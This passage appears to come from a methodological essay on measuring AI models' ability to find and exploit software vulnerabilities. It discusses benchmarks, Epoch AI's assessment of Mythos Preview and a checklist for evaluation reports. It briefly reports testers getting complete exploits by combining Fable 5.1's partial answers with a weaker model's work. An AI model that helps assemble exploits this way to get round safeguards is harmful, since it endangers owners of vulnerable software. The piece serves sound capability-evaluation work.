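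Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It got no complete exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions, its testers got a complete exploit by combining Fable's answers with a less capable model's work. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well unaided. To test this, the evaluator could give the less capable model the same tasks without Fable's help and compare the success rates to see how much Fable had contributed.

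### Counts of discovered flaws

A developer can also cite the number of flaws a model has found in real software as evidence of its capability. This count is hard to interpret without a denominator, such as the amount of code searched, the number of runs or the money spent. *CyberGym* provides one. Its agents searched 431 projects and found 25 previously unknown vulnerabilities, about one for every 17 projects. Comparing another model with this figure would require the same projects and a similar budget.

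Epoch AI faced this problem in June 2026, when it examined Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a leap in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. For exploitation, it combined about 15 benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploitation was real.

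It had no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it counted the high and critical vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations. These exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April, when Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners, and by 262% in May. The partners also reported good results. Palo Alto Networks, for instance, said frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in less than three weeks.

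But Anthropic had also given its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software. More searching could have produced much of the rise even if the model was no better at finding flaws. Shi and colleagues measured such an effect in CyberGym-E2E. The share of tasks in which Opus 4.5 found and repaired a flaw rose from 11.0% with a $5 spending limit to 19.2% with a $10 limit and 34.1% with no limit, a threefold increase with the same model. By comparison, the count of published vulnerabilities in May was about 3.6 times the baseline.

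Epoch AI also cites evidence that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased. This claim would be stronger evidence if it came with results on the repaired versions of the same code.

Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. Several AI tools had reportedly scanned curl before, and Epoch AI infers that they had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview could find. That is possible, but the number of flaws left in curl is unknown. If almost none were left, even a much more skilled model would have found very little.

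Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably comes more from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. A stricter reporting threshold alone could explain the fewer false alarms, but greater skill is likely too, because a model that can build exploits can test suspected flaws before reporting them. Testing gives it better evidence than reading the code alone.

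A direct comparison could have shown how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. An evaluator would run Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, several times each on the same project versions, with the same prompts and at several spending limits. Experts would then check the findings without knowing which model had produced them. Mythos Preview would be the better bug finder if it found more real flaws at the same cost with no more false alarms. If the two models found similar numbers of real flaws at each spending limit, the extra money would be the more likely explanation for the spike.

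The partners could have provided evidence more easily by publishing how much they spent, how much code they searched and how many findings they rejected. They could also have run Opus 4.6 on a sample of the files in which Mythos Preview had found a flaw. That sample would favour Mythos Preview, because it would leave out flaws that only Opus could find. To correct for this, they would also have to run Mythos Preview on files in which Opus had found a flaw.

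The closest published comparison is the OSS-Fuzz test, on which Mythos Preview triggered a crash 76.7% of the time and Opus 4.8 61.5%. This gap is probably too large to be chance, and it suggests that Mythos Preview is somewhat better at finding flaws. But the test counts only flaws that the model can trigger, so part of the gap may come from Mythos Preview's greater ability to exploit them.

### What an evaluation report should state

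Readers need the following information to judge whether a low score reflects low capability:

- The exact version of the model. Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement over Mythos Preview to tests of an early internal version, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners.
- The full prompts and the harness. In Shi and colleagues' test, Sonnet 4.5 triggered a crash in 18.1% of tasks with the Claude Code harness and in only 9.3% with OpenHands.
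- Which safeguards were on, how many requests the model refused and how many went to another model.
- The number of runs per task, the attempts allowed in each run, and the limits on time and money. The report should also give the share of runs that reached a limit and the share that stopped early.
- The results on safe controls, such as repaired versions of the vulnerable code, including the number of items and the false-alarm rate. For a test that requires a crash, the report should state whether the evaluator also ran each input on the repaired program.
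- The hit rate and false-alarm rate under at least one strict and one lenient prompt, with margins of error. If the model catches far more flaws under the lenient prompt, the strict result understates what a determined user could extract.
- The kinds of flaw that the test can't score, such as logic bugs in a test that requires a crash.
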